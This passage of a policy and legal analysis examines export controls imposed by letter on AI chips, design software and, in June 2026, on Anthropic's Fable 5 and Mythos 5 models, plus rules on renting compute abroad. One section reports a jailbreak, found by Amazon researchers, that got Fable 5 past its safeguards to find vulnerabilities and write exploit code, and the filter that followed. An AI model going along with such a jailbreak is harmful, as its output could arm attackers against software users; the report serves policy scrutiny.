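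A presumption changes the incentive more directly. A foundry that knows only a chip's manufacturing process needs a licence, and it can avoid one only by learning more about the designer or the transistor count. This burdens honest companies too, since they have to prove that their ordinary products are ordinary. Officials also have to enforce the presumption. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers.

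Few companies have applied for licences under knowledge-based requirements. When BIS searched its records for 2003, it found 149 that had. Others may have dropped suspicious sales instead of applying, which would also have kept the goods from the buyer, at least until it found another seller.

Under a declaration rule, ignorance of the use is no defence. A data-centre operator has to report its chips and power supply, which it must know to run the site, and it gains nothing by avoiding questions about its customers. BIS's 10-megawatt threshold currently prompts a supplier to ask more questions, but the supplier may keep the answers to itself. As a declaration threshold, it would put the site on a government list whatever the supplier asked. The 3-megawatt data centre in the example would be too small for that list, and the missing 12,500 chips would show up only if they went to a large enough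 site in a country with such a rule.

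## Licence requirements imposed by letter

The distributor in the example had to judge whether 12,500 unaccounted-for chips amounted to knowledge of a forbidden use. BIS can make that judgement unnecessary by writing to the seller that a sale needs a licence. The requirement then applies whatever the seller knew or suspected about the buyer. American lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and EU law has a similar procedure.

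### Who can send a notice, and on what grounds

Most of the clauses in Part 744 of the EAR let officials impose a licence requirement by letter. Under section 744.22(b), the Bureau of Industry and Security may tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports of any item subject to the EAR. Officials must see an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries, or be diverted there for that purpose. They can notify one company or publish the notice for everyone. They can also give notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

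An "unacceptable risk" is a lower standard than the "high probability" that counts as knowledge when an exporter judges a sale for itself. Officials also don't have to show the exporter their evidence, which may come from intelligence that no compliance department could obtain.

Each notice must still be based on a use or user that the clause names. The microprocessor clause allowed notices only for one list entry and for specified end users (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2011). In the test sale of 163,000 unlisted chips, BIS could cite the risk that the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer, but not the risk of frontier training, because no clause names that use.

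In the EU, national governments send the notices under Article 4 of the 2021 regulation. A government that sends one must tell its customs service immediately. Where appropriate, it also tells the other member states and the European Commission which items and end users are involved, unless it considers the information too sensitive. The other states must give the information due consideration, but the notice does not bind their exporters, whose own governments would have to notify them separately.

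The rules on refusals are stricter. A state that refuses a licence notifies the others. Before any of them approves an essentially identical sale, it must consult the state that refused. It may still approve the sale, but it must then explain its decision to the other states and the Commission. This makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for the most lenient government.

### Chips and design software

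On 26 August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China, though no list entry then required one. Officials cited the risk of military use. Their letter also set an unpublished performance threshold, covering any future NVIDIA chip that roughly matched the A100 in both processing speed and connection speed. NVIDIA warned investors that it might lose $400 million of sales that quarter. Within days, officials allowed it to continue some development work and to ship through Hong Kong for another year. AMD received a similar notice covering its MI250 chip but expected little effect on its business. Six weeks later BIS published entry 3A090, which used the same combination of speeds and applied to every seller.

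The next letters concerned chips that NVIDIA and AMD had designed to comply with the published rules. On 9 April 2025 officials told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later they added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The H20 was below the processing thresholds, so officials defined the controlled chips by memory and connection speed. AMD received a notice covering its MI308. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and AMD took a charge of about $800 million. In July both companies said that officials had promised them licences. In August President Trump announced that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from the sales. The chips still needed licences, but a requirement that had nearly banned the sales now worked more like a charge on them.

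In May 2025 BIS wrote to the three main suppliers of chip-design software, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. The software fell under entries that, like 3A991, normally require no licence for China. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May, so for six days Synopsys could lawfully make sales that Cadence could not. Synopsys stopped its sales in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS cancelled the licence requirement on 2 July, while the United States and China were carrying out a trade truce. The timing suggests that officials valued the letters for bargaining as well as for security.

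According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment, and often follows them with public restrictions. The government does not publish the letters. The cases above are well documented mainly because publicly traded companies have to tell their investors about large losses. If BIS sent a letter about unlisted chips to a small private distributor, the public might never hear of it.

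### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same instrument on an AI model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both ran on the same model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive work.

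The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report. That included foreign employees at Anthropic's offices in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

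He cited section 744.22(b) and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) as legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The latter provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check the nationality of its hundreds of millions of users in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A chip company, by contrast, can usually comply with a letter by withholding shipments from certain customers.

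Allies also lost access to the models. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had been testing them when they became unavailable. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

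On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter removing the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Under the conditions reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. The government thus used a temporary licence requirement to obtain commitments that outlasted it.

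### Two accounts of what happened

Both sides agree that the trouble began with Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around the model's safeguards, and Amazon told officials on Thursday 11 June.

According to the government, the jailbreak was serious and Anthropic would not deal with it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, cites a source familiar with the calls who said the company had brushed off the government's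 initial concerns.

People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. They say an official called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a national security threat without describing it. They also say Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

Anthropic's fullest technical reply is *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which acknowledges that Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities in the Amazon tests and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more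 than 99 per cent of the time but also increased refusals of harmless programming requests.

*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds a possible motive that neither side has confirmed. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not say what evidence they had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

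Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but its claim about weaker models is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government's reaction was disproportionate. Officials have published no technical findings, so outsiders can test only Anthropic's claims.

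### Is using a hosted model an export?

If a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the lawyer receives an answer while the model's weights stay on a server. The June letter could cover this only if the model was an item subject to the EAR and answering the question counted as exporting the model.

The first point is doubtful. The EAR covers "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use another good. Mayer Brown point out that Lutnick did not identify the goods for which Fable 5 was required. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, applied to weights and not to models as such.

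The second point caused more argument. When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the EAR treats the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer who shows a foreign colleague the design of a missile part has made one. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a prompt and its answer are different. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. BIS had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR, in opinions that companies had relied on for years.

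The government's best reply is that distillation could let users extract much of the technology without seeing the weights. The essay answers that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that a computer runs, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every answer a release. Distillation also takes many queries, so it would better justify a limit on bulk use than a ban on the lawyer's single question.

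Rozenshtein also suggests treating particular answers as the export. Working instructions for a cyberattack might count as technology for using controlled hacking tools, and the user does receive them. This fits the government's fear better than the access theory does. But it covers only dangerous answers, so to justify blocking the rest, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the two, which the parties disputed.

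Even if access is an export, the two legal grounds fit the order poorly. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a few countries, but the order also applied to Canada and Britain. The section's reference to diversion could partly justify this wider scope, because a Chinese agency could use an account in a third country, just as it could buy chips through one. But Lutnick did not make that argument, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

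The 2018 act is more helpful to the government on geography, and it expressly mentions interim controls imposed by informing a person that a licence is required. But it is meant for technologies the government has identified through a set process. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the act's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. They also asked what evidence supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk.

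Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June to cancel the order. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws. The case would have been difficult because the act exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action, leaving mainly claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute. Legion dropped the suit after the department lifted the controls, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records, so no judge ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export.

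In June, Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacked that power under existing law. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has.

### A fast instrument without a published standard

A letter is the only catch-all control that lets officials stop a shipment of unlisted chips at short notice, even if the seller has asked no questions and noticed nothing. If officials learn on Monday that 20,000 chips are going to a suspicious warehouse, they can stop the shipment on Tuesday. They do not have to revise a threshold or define frontier training for the whole industry, and the buyer gets no warning that would let it stockpile. However, they do need to connect the sale to a use that a clause already names.

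Officials can use this power only if they find out about the sale in time. Sellers of unlisted goods file no licence applications, so officials have to learn of it from intelligence, a competitor or the seller itself. A letter also binds only the seller that receives it. If BIS stops one distributor, the buyer can place the same order with another, and officials have to find that order as well.

Imposing licence requirements by letter can discourage companies from sharing the information that governments need to issue the letters. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the Anthropic case could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. Chip sellers have a similar reason to withhold information, because reporting an odd customer may lead to a letter that ends the sale. The EU's duty to notify reduces this problem in principle, but only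 for exporters who are already aware of a forbidden purpose.

There is also no public test for when a letter is justified. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two that officials might apply. The first is whether a model gives an adversary something it cannot get elsewhere, and the second is whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, even if other models share it. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would have been a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks there is a serious case for the second test, because nobody can take back an ability that has spread, but that test could cover nearly every leading model.

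Officials face the same choice with chips. A letter requiring a licence for the H20 costs NVIDIA billions and denies Chinese companies little if they can already buy a comparable chip at home. But if officials care about China's total computing capacity, every additional chip matters. NVIDIA could not tell from the published rules which view the government would take, and in 2025 the government switched from one to the other within four months.

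An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government before release. This was in effect a threshold, but developers had no published way to measure their models against it. In August, five U.S. senators (2026) asked for the criteria, the legal authorities and the appeals procedure. That month the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models but did not release it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

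Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing the reason for stopping a shipment might expose an informant or show other smugglers how BIS identified the buyer. This justifies withholding the facts of a case, but not the standard that officials apply to them. BIS could publish the standard, let each letter expire after a few months unless a public rule replaced it, and give the recipient a way to contest the letter. The August 2022 letters came close to the second of these proposals, since BIS turned them into a rule within six weeks. The later letters led instead to licences, a revenue demand or a quiet withdrawal.

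### What another government could check

If the United States and several allies agreed to keep unlisted chips away from frontier training in certain countries, and Washington promised to impose its licence requirements by letter, the allies would have to take the American government's word for how many letters BIS had sent, what they covered and whether it had since withdrawn them. They could not confirm this from export data, because customs figures are too coarse to separate one model of chip from another and a drop in chip exports might have other causes.

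The EU's exchange of notices and refusals is the closest existing solution. A treaty could copy it by requiring each government to tell the others, in confidence, the item, end user and expiry date in every notice. It could also require governments to consult each other before approving a sale that a partner had refused. But the EU members that do this share a regulation and a court, and even they may withhold sensitive notices. Governments that trust each other less would probably withhold more, and the most sensitive notices are likely to concern the most important buyers.

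The events of June 2026 made such trust harder to build. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that the United States can withdraw access to frontier AI within days, without notice and regardless of alliances. Politicians in France and Britain reached much the same conclusion, and some members of the European Parliament called the American power a "kill switch". An ally that had just lost access to a model because of an unexplained letter might hesitate to rely on the same procedure for its security.

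A rival such as China would have even less reason to accept the letters as evidence of restraint, because it could not see them and American officials have cancelled some as part of a trade deal. Even a complete set of letters would show only which sellers had been warned. To learn whether the chips had arrived anyway, a treaty partner would need to count them where they were running.

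## Whether renting computing power is an export

A company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on them in a data centre in another country. It uploads its data and code, trains the model there remotely and downloads the result, while the chips stay where they are. Renting can also be much cheaper for a single project. The 120-day run of 10²⁶ operations from earlier sections would use 24,400 H100s for a total of about 70 million chip-hours. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost roughly $140 million, compared with about $700 million to buy the chips.

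Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in Malaysia even if shipping those chips to it in China required a licence. The US government has now closed part of this gap by adding a condition to the sale of chips, but it left the legal status of renting almost unchanged.

### The cloud computing opinions

American rules define an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, or a transfer of control over certain spacecraft (Hamamoto, 2026, *Does letting someone use a GPU over the network count*). A data centre that runs a customer's job does none of these things.

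A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to "grid" and "cloud" computing. In an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009, BIS replied that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and it did not become the exporter if the customer sent the results abroad.

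A provider that sent controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer would still be exporting them. Section 744.6, the rule on support by US persons, still applied to a provider that knew its service would directly help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons. But the company had told BIS that it could not see which programs its customers ran, so it would rarely have known this.

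The opinion also addressed an existing rule that let companies export some computers without a licence as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

A list of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinions* includes another on cloud computing from January 2011. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the 2009 reasoning to software that customers use on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS found that this use was not an export of software, so even foreign government agencies that would normally need a licence for certain encryption products could use them on an American server without one.

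BIS wrote these opinions years before it created the entry for AI chips. After the October 2022 controls, a commenter pointed out that renting could undermine them and asked BIS to clarify its position. BIS replied in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" about China's use of rented computing and was still considering a response, according to Hamamoto, who quotes the reply. It did not withdraw the opinions. In April 2026 a House committee on China described restrictions on using the chips through the cloud as "non-existent".

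Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies obtained by renting. Hamamoto discusses an estimate that renting could increase China's access to advanced computing by about 60 per cent, but that figure was the low end of the original range, and the high end was more than ten times higher. Hamamoto also objects to calling the practice "evasion", because the rules did not forbid it.

### The same gap in Europe and Japan

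The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation leads to much the same result. It defines an export of goods by the customs procedures for goods leaving the EU. For software and technology, the definition covers sending them electronically to a destination outside the EU, including making them available electronically to people there. A chip in a Frankfurt data centre does not leave the EU when a company in Shanghai rents it, and computing time is neither software nor technology, so renting out the chip is not an export on the regulation's wording.

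If the provider had installed controlled software on the rented machines, a European authority could treat remote use of that software as "making available" and therefore as an export, although BIS reached the opposite conclusion in 2014. Article 8, on technical assistance, might also apply, but its basic rule covers only services that relate to listed items and serve weapons or military purposes. Under that rule, a European provider might need permission to host a nerve-agent project on listed hardware, but not to host an ordinary frontier training run.

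Japan has the same gap, according to Hamamoto. Its export law defines goods as movable property, and the servers do not move. Computing time is not technology either, because the trade ministry's guidance defines technology as specific information needed to design, make or use goods. But under the same guidance, a company that lets a foreign customer use a controlled program on a server is providing that program, even if the customer never downloads it. Japan and the United States treat computing power alike but differ on the software running on it.

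A host country could also lose business by closing the gap. In January 2026 a Japanese government panel recommended stronger protection for data in data centres and the cloud, but warned that regulation should not unduly impede building data centres.

### Warnings, identity checks and a bill

In May 2025 BIS explained how its existing weapons clauses applied to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), dated 13 May, describes three situations in which a company might need a licence:

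- An exporter sends chips to a compute-rental company that will use them to train models for customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau.
- A rental company starts using chips it already has for such training, which counts as a transfer because their use has changed.
- A US person supports such training, for example by working for the data centre.

In each case the person must know that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The part about US persons comes closest to controlling the rental service itself, because it can apply even if no one transfers a chip. But an American company that hosted a civilian training run for a Chinese customer would still not have needed a licence under the statement.

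BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List if they trained models that "could support" weapons or military-intelligence work for customers from the same countries, even if the companies had broken no rule. That threat covers far more models than the licence requirement, since almost any capable general-purpose model could support such work. It might lead a data-centre operator that depends on American chips to turn away Chinese customers, but BIS would have to find out whom the operator was serving before it could list the company.

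A January 2024 BIS proposal would have given the government that information from American providers. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks rested on a presidential order of January 2021, and the training reports rested on Executive Order 14110 of 2023. BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports but left the basis for the checks. The summary of BIS's November 2026 rule does not list the proposal among its changes.

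Such a rule would have required a provider to keep records on every foreign customer, even those it had no reason to suspect. But it would not have covered a Malaysian company that owned its data centre and had no connection to an American cloud provider.

Congress has considered giving BIS direct power over remote access. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it died in the Senate. The House passed a second version on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. A separate Senate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two sponsors from each party. Hamamoto, whose article was last updated on 4 October 2026, reports that neither had become law and compares the three texts:

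| | House, 2024 | House, January 2026 | Senate bill, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Those on the control list, wherever they are | Any item subject to the 2018 export control act | Those on the control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Any foreign person | Foreign persons of concern |
| Risk | Specified risks | Any serious risk to national security or foreign policy, if the Commerce Secretary finds that the item's use could pose one | Specified risks |

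The texts leave the definition of an export unchanged and make "remote access" a separate activity that BIS can license. In the House version, that activity includes providing remote access as well as using it.

For unlisted chips, the 2026 House version is the most useful of the three. It covers any item subject to the act, so BIS could require a licence to rent out a large cluster of H20-type chips without adding the chip to 3A090. The Senate bill could probably cover those chips too, because they fall under entry 3A991, which is part of the control list even though ordinary sales to China under it need no licence. The House text also defines remote access to include access on a "reckless, or negligent basis", so BIS might be able to act against a careless provider that did not know who its customer was.

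That power would disrupt a business built on the 2009 opinion, under which providers did not have to ask about nationality. Hamamoto found little open opposition in Congress but notes that the drafts became narrower in several respects. The 2024 House text expressly applied regardless of where the item was, which would have included chips in American data centres, but the 2026 text omits that phrase. The Senate bill would also expire after ten years.

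### How section 744.24 works

Without waiting for the bill, BIS added an end-use clause, section 744.24, to the EAR in November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for chips that a data centre will use to rent out computing power on a large scale. Because the clause controls the chips, the rental service itself can stay outside the EAR, consistent with BIS's 2009 position. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule substantially narrows the old exemption without entirely overturning it.

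According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the clause applies when a person exports, re-exports or transfers covered items with knowledge that they are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. Morrison Foerster give the details:

- **Items.** The clause covers chips in entry 3A090, computers containing them in entry 4A090, related items in other entries, such as servers, and the associated software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.
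- **Volume.** The computing power must exceed 12 million TPP in total.
- **Customers.** The power must go to, or be for, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

The restriction depends on where the customer is headquartered, so the data centre can be anywhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes it as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. The restriction also covers indirect access. If a broker in Singapore rents 2,000 H100s and sublets them to a company in Hangzhou, the chip exporter needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement.

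Unlike the May 2025 statement, the clause does not require a military purpose and is not limited to training. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power on a scale suitable for "training or running" advanced models. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for these models only because an executive order required agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, which are those whose operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator with 500 H100s in each of two linked buildings is over the limit if it rents all of them to Chinese companies. The firm suggests that operators consider keeping the computing power they provide to customers from the restricted countries separate from the rest.

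BIS's explanation leaves some doubt about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers together. It refers in one place to power for "an entity" and in another to power for "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data centre could rent just under 12 million TPP to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence, rather than just under 12 million in total.

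An exporter often cannot know who will rent the chips two years later, so the clause also covers changes of use. Suppose a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s for local customers. A Chinese company rents 500 of them, or 7.9 million TPP, and the operator needs no licence. A few months later the company asks for 300 more, which would bring its total to 12.7 million TPP. Under the EAR, supplying them would be a transfer within Japan, and the operator would need a licence from BIS even though it had no part in the original export and Japanese law would not treat the rental as an export.

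The operator also cannot avoid the clause by building the chips into a foreign product. Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally exclude foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American content, but Section 744.24 removes that exclusion for covered American items.

The clause seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States. BIS describes it as a control on exports, re-exports and transfers involving overseas data centres. On that reading, a Chinese company could still rent 24,400 H100s in Texas, and the provider would need a licence only if another rule applied, for example because it knew of a weapons project. American officials can investigate a data centre in Texas much more easily than one in Malaysia, but they would first need a reason to open an investigation.

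### The recommender exception and the licence policy

The exception for commercial recommender systems covers those used by social networks as well as online shops. A Chinese company such as ByteDance, which created TikTok, could therefore rent a large cluster abroad to recommend videos, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance wanted to train a language model there.

The same chips can do both jobs, and a customer could change from one to the other overnight. The company that wrote to BIS in 2008 said it could not see what its customers were running. A provider that relies on the exception today would have to find a way to check, perhaps by looking at how heavily the chips communicate with each other or asking for access to logs, or else accept the customer's word.

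BIS will review licence applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that Chinese-owned companies still face, under BIS's January 2026 policy, when they want to buy listed chips for their own operations outside China. It is closer to the policy for selling H200s to buyers in China. Those sales, too, carry a condition on remote use, which requires the buyer to screen out unauthorised users. Under the January rule in the Federal Register, these include parties barred under Part 744.

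Under case-by-case review, the same text could lead to very different policies. Officials might approve most applications and use the conditions to learn who rents what, or they might approve very few.

### Data centres that already have Chinese customers

Data centres that provided more than 12 million TPP to covered customers before publication have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one after that date will "face future export restrictions".

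It is less obvious how an export rule can apply to operators whose chips arrived long ago, since an operator that keeps serving the same customer does not change how the chips are used. BIS's wording is consistent with this difficulty, because BIS threatens to cut off future chips and does not mention fines for past ones. This is still a strong threat to a business that has to replace its hardware every few years.

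The legality of some earlier deployments is disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule contains "significant but contestable" assertions by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the status of data centres that gave companies from these countries remote access. BIS calls the new clause "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in the same countries, wherever the chips were going.

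Much could depend on the word "for". If a Malaysian operator ordered 5,000 H100s because a Chinese company had promised to rent all of them for five years, the chips were arguably for the Chinese company, even though the operator owned them. BIS had restated the older requirement in guidance. In June, the trade-law article *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) described that guidance as applying to chips "destined for" such companies. The guidance treated genuine data-centre operators separately.

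The operator can reasonably reply that BIS had said since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. In 2023, BIS acknowledged the problem of Chinese companies renting computing power, but said only that it was considering what to do. If the older rule had already covered these deals, BIS would have had less need for a new one. This argument is strongest for a data centre with many customers and weakest for one that a Chinese company designed, financed and used alone.

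The answer could determine whether exporters face large civil penalties. The older requirement applies to listed chips regardless of what the exporter knew about their use, so BIS could seek penalties from an exporter that had honestly relied on the cloud opinions.

### How much computing power the limit allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 H100s

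Dividing the limit by 16 gives the total speed of those chips at 16 bits, which is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations a second. Running at 40 per cent of that speed for a year (31.5 million seconds), they would perform:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and about a tenth of the 10²⁶ used in the American rules. A customer at the limit could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, in a little over four months. If the customer trained at 8 bits, as DeepSeek largely did, it could train up to twice as fast and pass the EU threshold in just over six months.

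The clause would catch clusters that the supercomputer clause misses. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had about two-thirds of the capacity needed to count as a supercomputer, but their combined TPP is about 32 million, nearly three times the new limit. But the two clauses apply in different places. The supercomputer rules would apply to a Chinese developer building such a cluster at home, and section 744.24 would apply to one renting it abroad.

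A customer that trains at 8 bits can get about a third less computation under the limit from NVIDIA's newer GB300s than from H100s. The limit equals 200 GB300s, because TPP counts their very fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, those 200 chips perform about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, compared with 1.5 × 10¹⁸ for the 758 H100s.

### Splitting the demand

A customer can stay under the limit by renting from several companies whose data centres are not linked. To rent the equivalent of DeepSeek's cluster, it would need only three providers:

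2,048 ÷ 3 ≈ 683 chips each, or about 10.8 million TPP

The 120-day run of 10²⁶ operations would need 33 providers, each supplying about 740 H100s, or 11.7 million TPP. The chips at each site would draw about half a megawatt, which on its own is below the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises suppliers to look more closely at a data centre.

Training one model across 33 sites is difficult. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, so a complete set of updates at 16 bits per parameter would be about 1.3 trillion bytes. Sending it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 18 minutes, while a training step on a large cluster may take seconds. Developers can reduce the problem by compressing the updates or by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. They may lose some efficiency and would have to manage 33 contracts and 33 sets of equipment.

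Much of the work in AI development is easier to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a developer can have copies of the model generate answers at many sites and collect only the answers and their scores. The copies need new parameters from time to time but do not have to exchange data with each other at every step. A company could also run separate experiments, prepare training data or serve customers at different sites. It could then keep its most closely connected chips, perhaps in China, for the part of training that needs them.

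BIS might argue that the customer had linked the data centres by running one job across them. At least for a single training run, the sites could reasonably be said to share resources as a unified whole. But each provider would see only its own 740 chips and might know nothing about the other 32 providers. An exporter or operator needs a licence only if it has knowledge, so the combined total would not affect a provider until it learned of the wider arrangement. The customer could make that less likely by using a different subsidiary for each contract.

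BIS could instead require every provider to report customers from the restricted countries, including those below the limit, and add up the reports itself. It now requires licences for advanced chips for five countries, and American companies that want to avoid applying for one must already report to it. Stan (2026) says in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that these reports are monthly.

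### Reactions to the rule

As Johnson notes, BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comments, relying on its powers under the 2018 export control act. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises affected companies to raise concerns about the 12 million limit and how BIS adds up linked sites. Shipments already on the way got a conditional 30-day grace period.

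The Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS will still have to answer companies' questions about the rule and decide on their applications. If its officials did not choose the wording, exporters may find it harder to predict how those officials will interpret it.

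China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The rule also puts pressure on the countries that host the data centres. BIS says it will look for governments that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system. This gives a government such as Malaysia's a reason to monitor its data centres, even if its own law allows them to serve Chinese customers. The government also has reason to resent the rule, since the country could lose both the customers and the chips.

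### Unlisted chips and a new threshold

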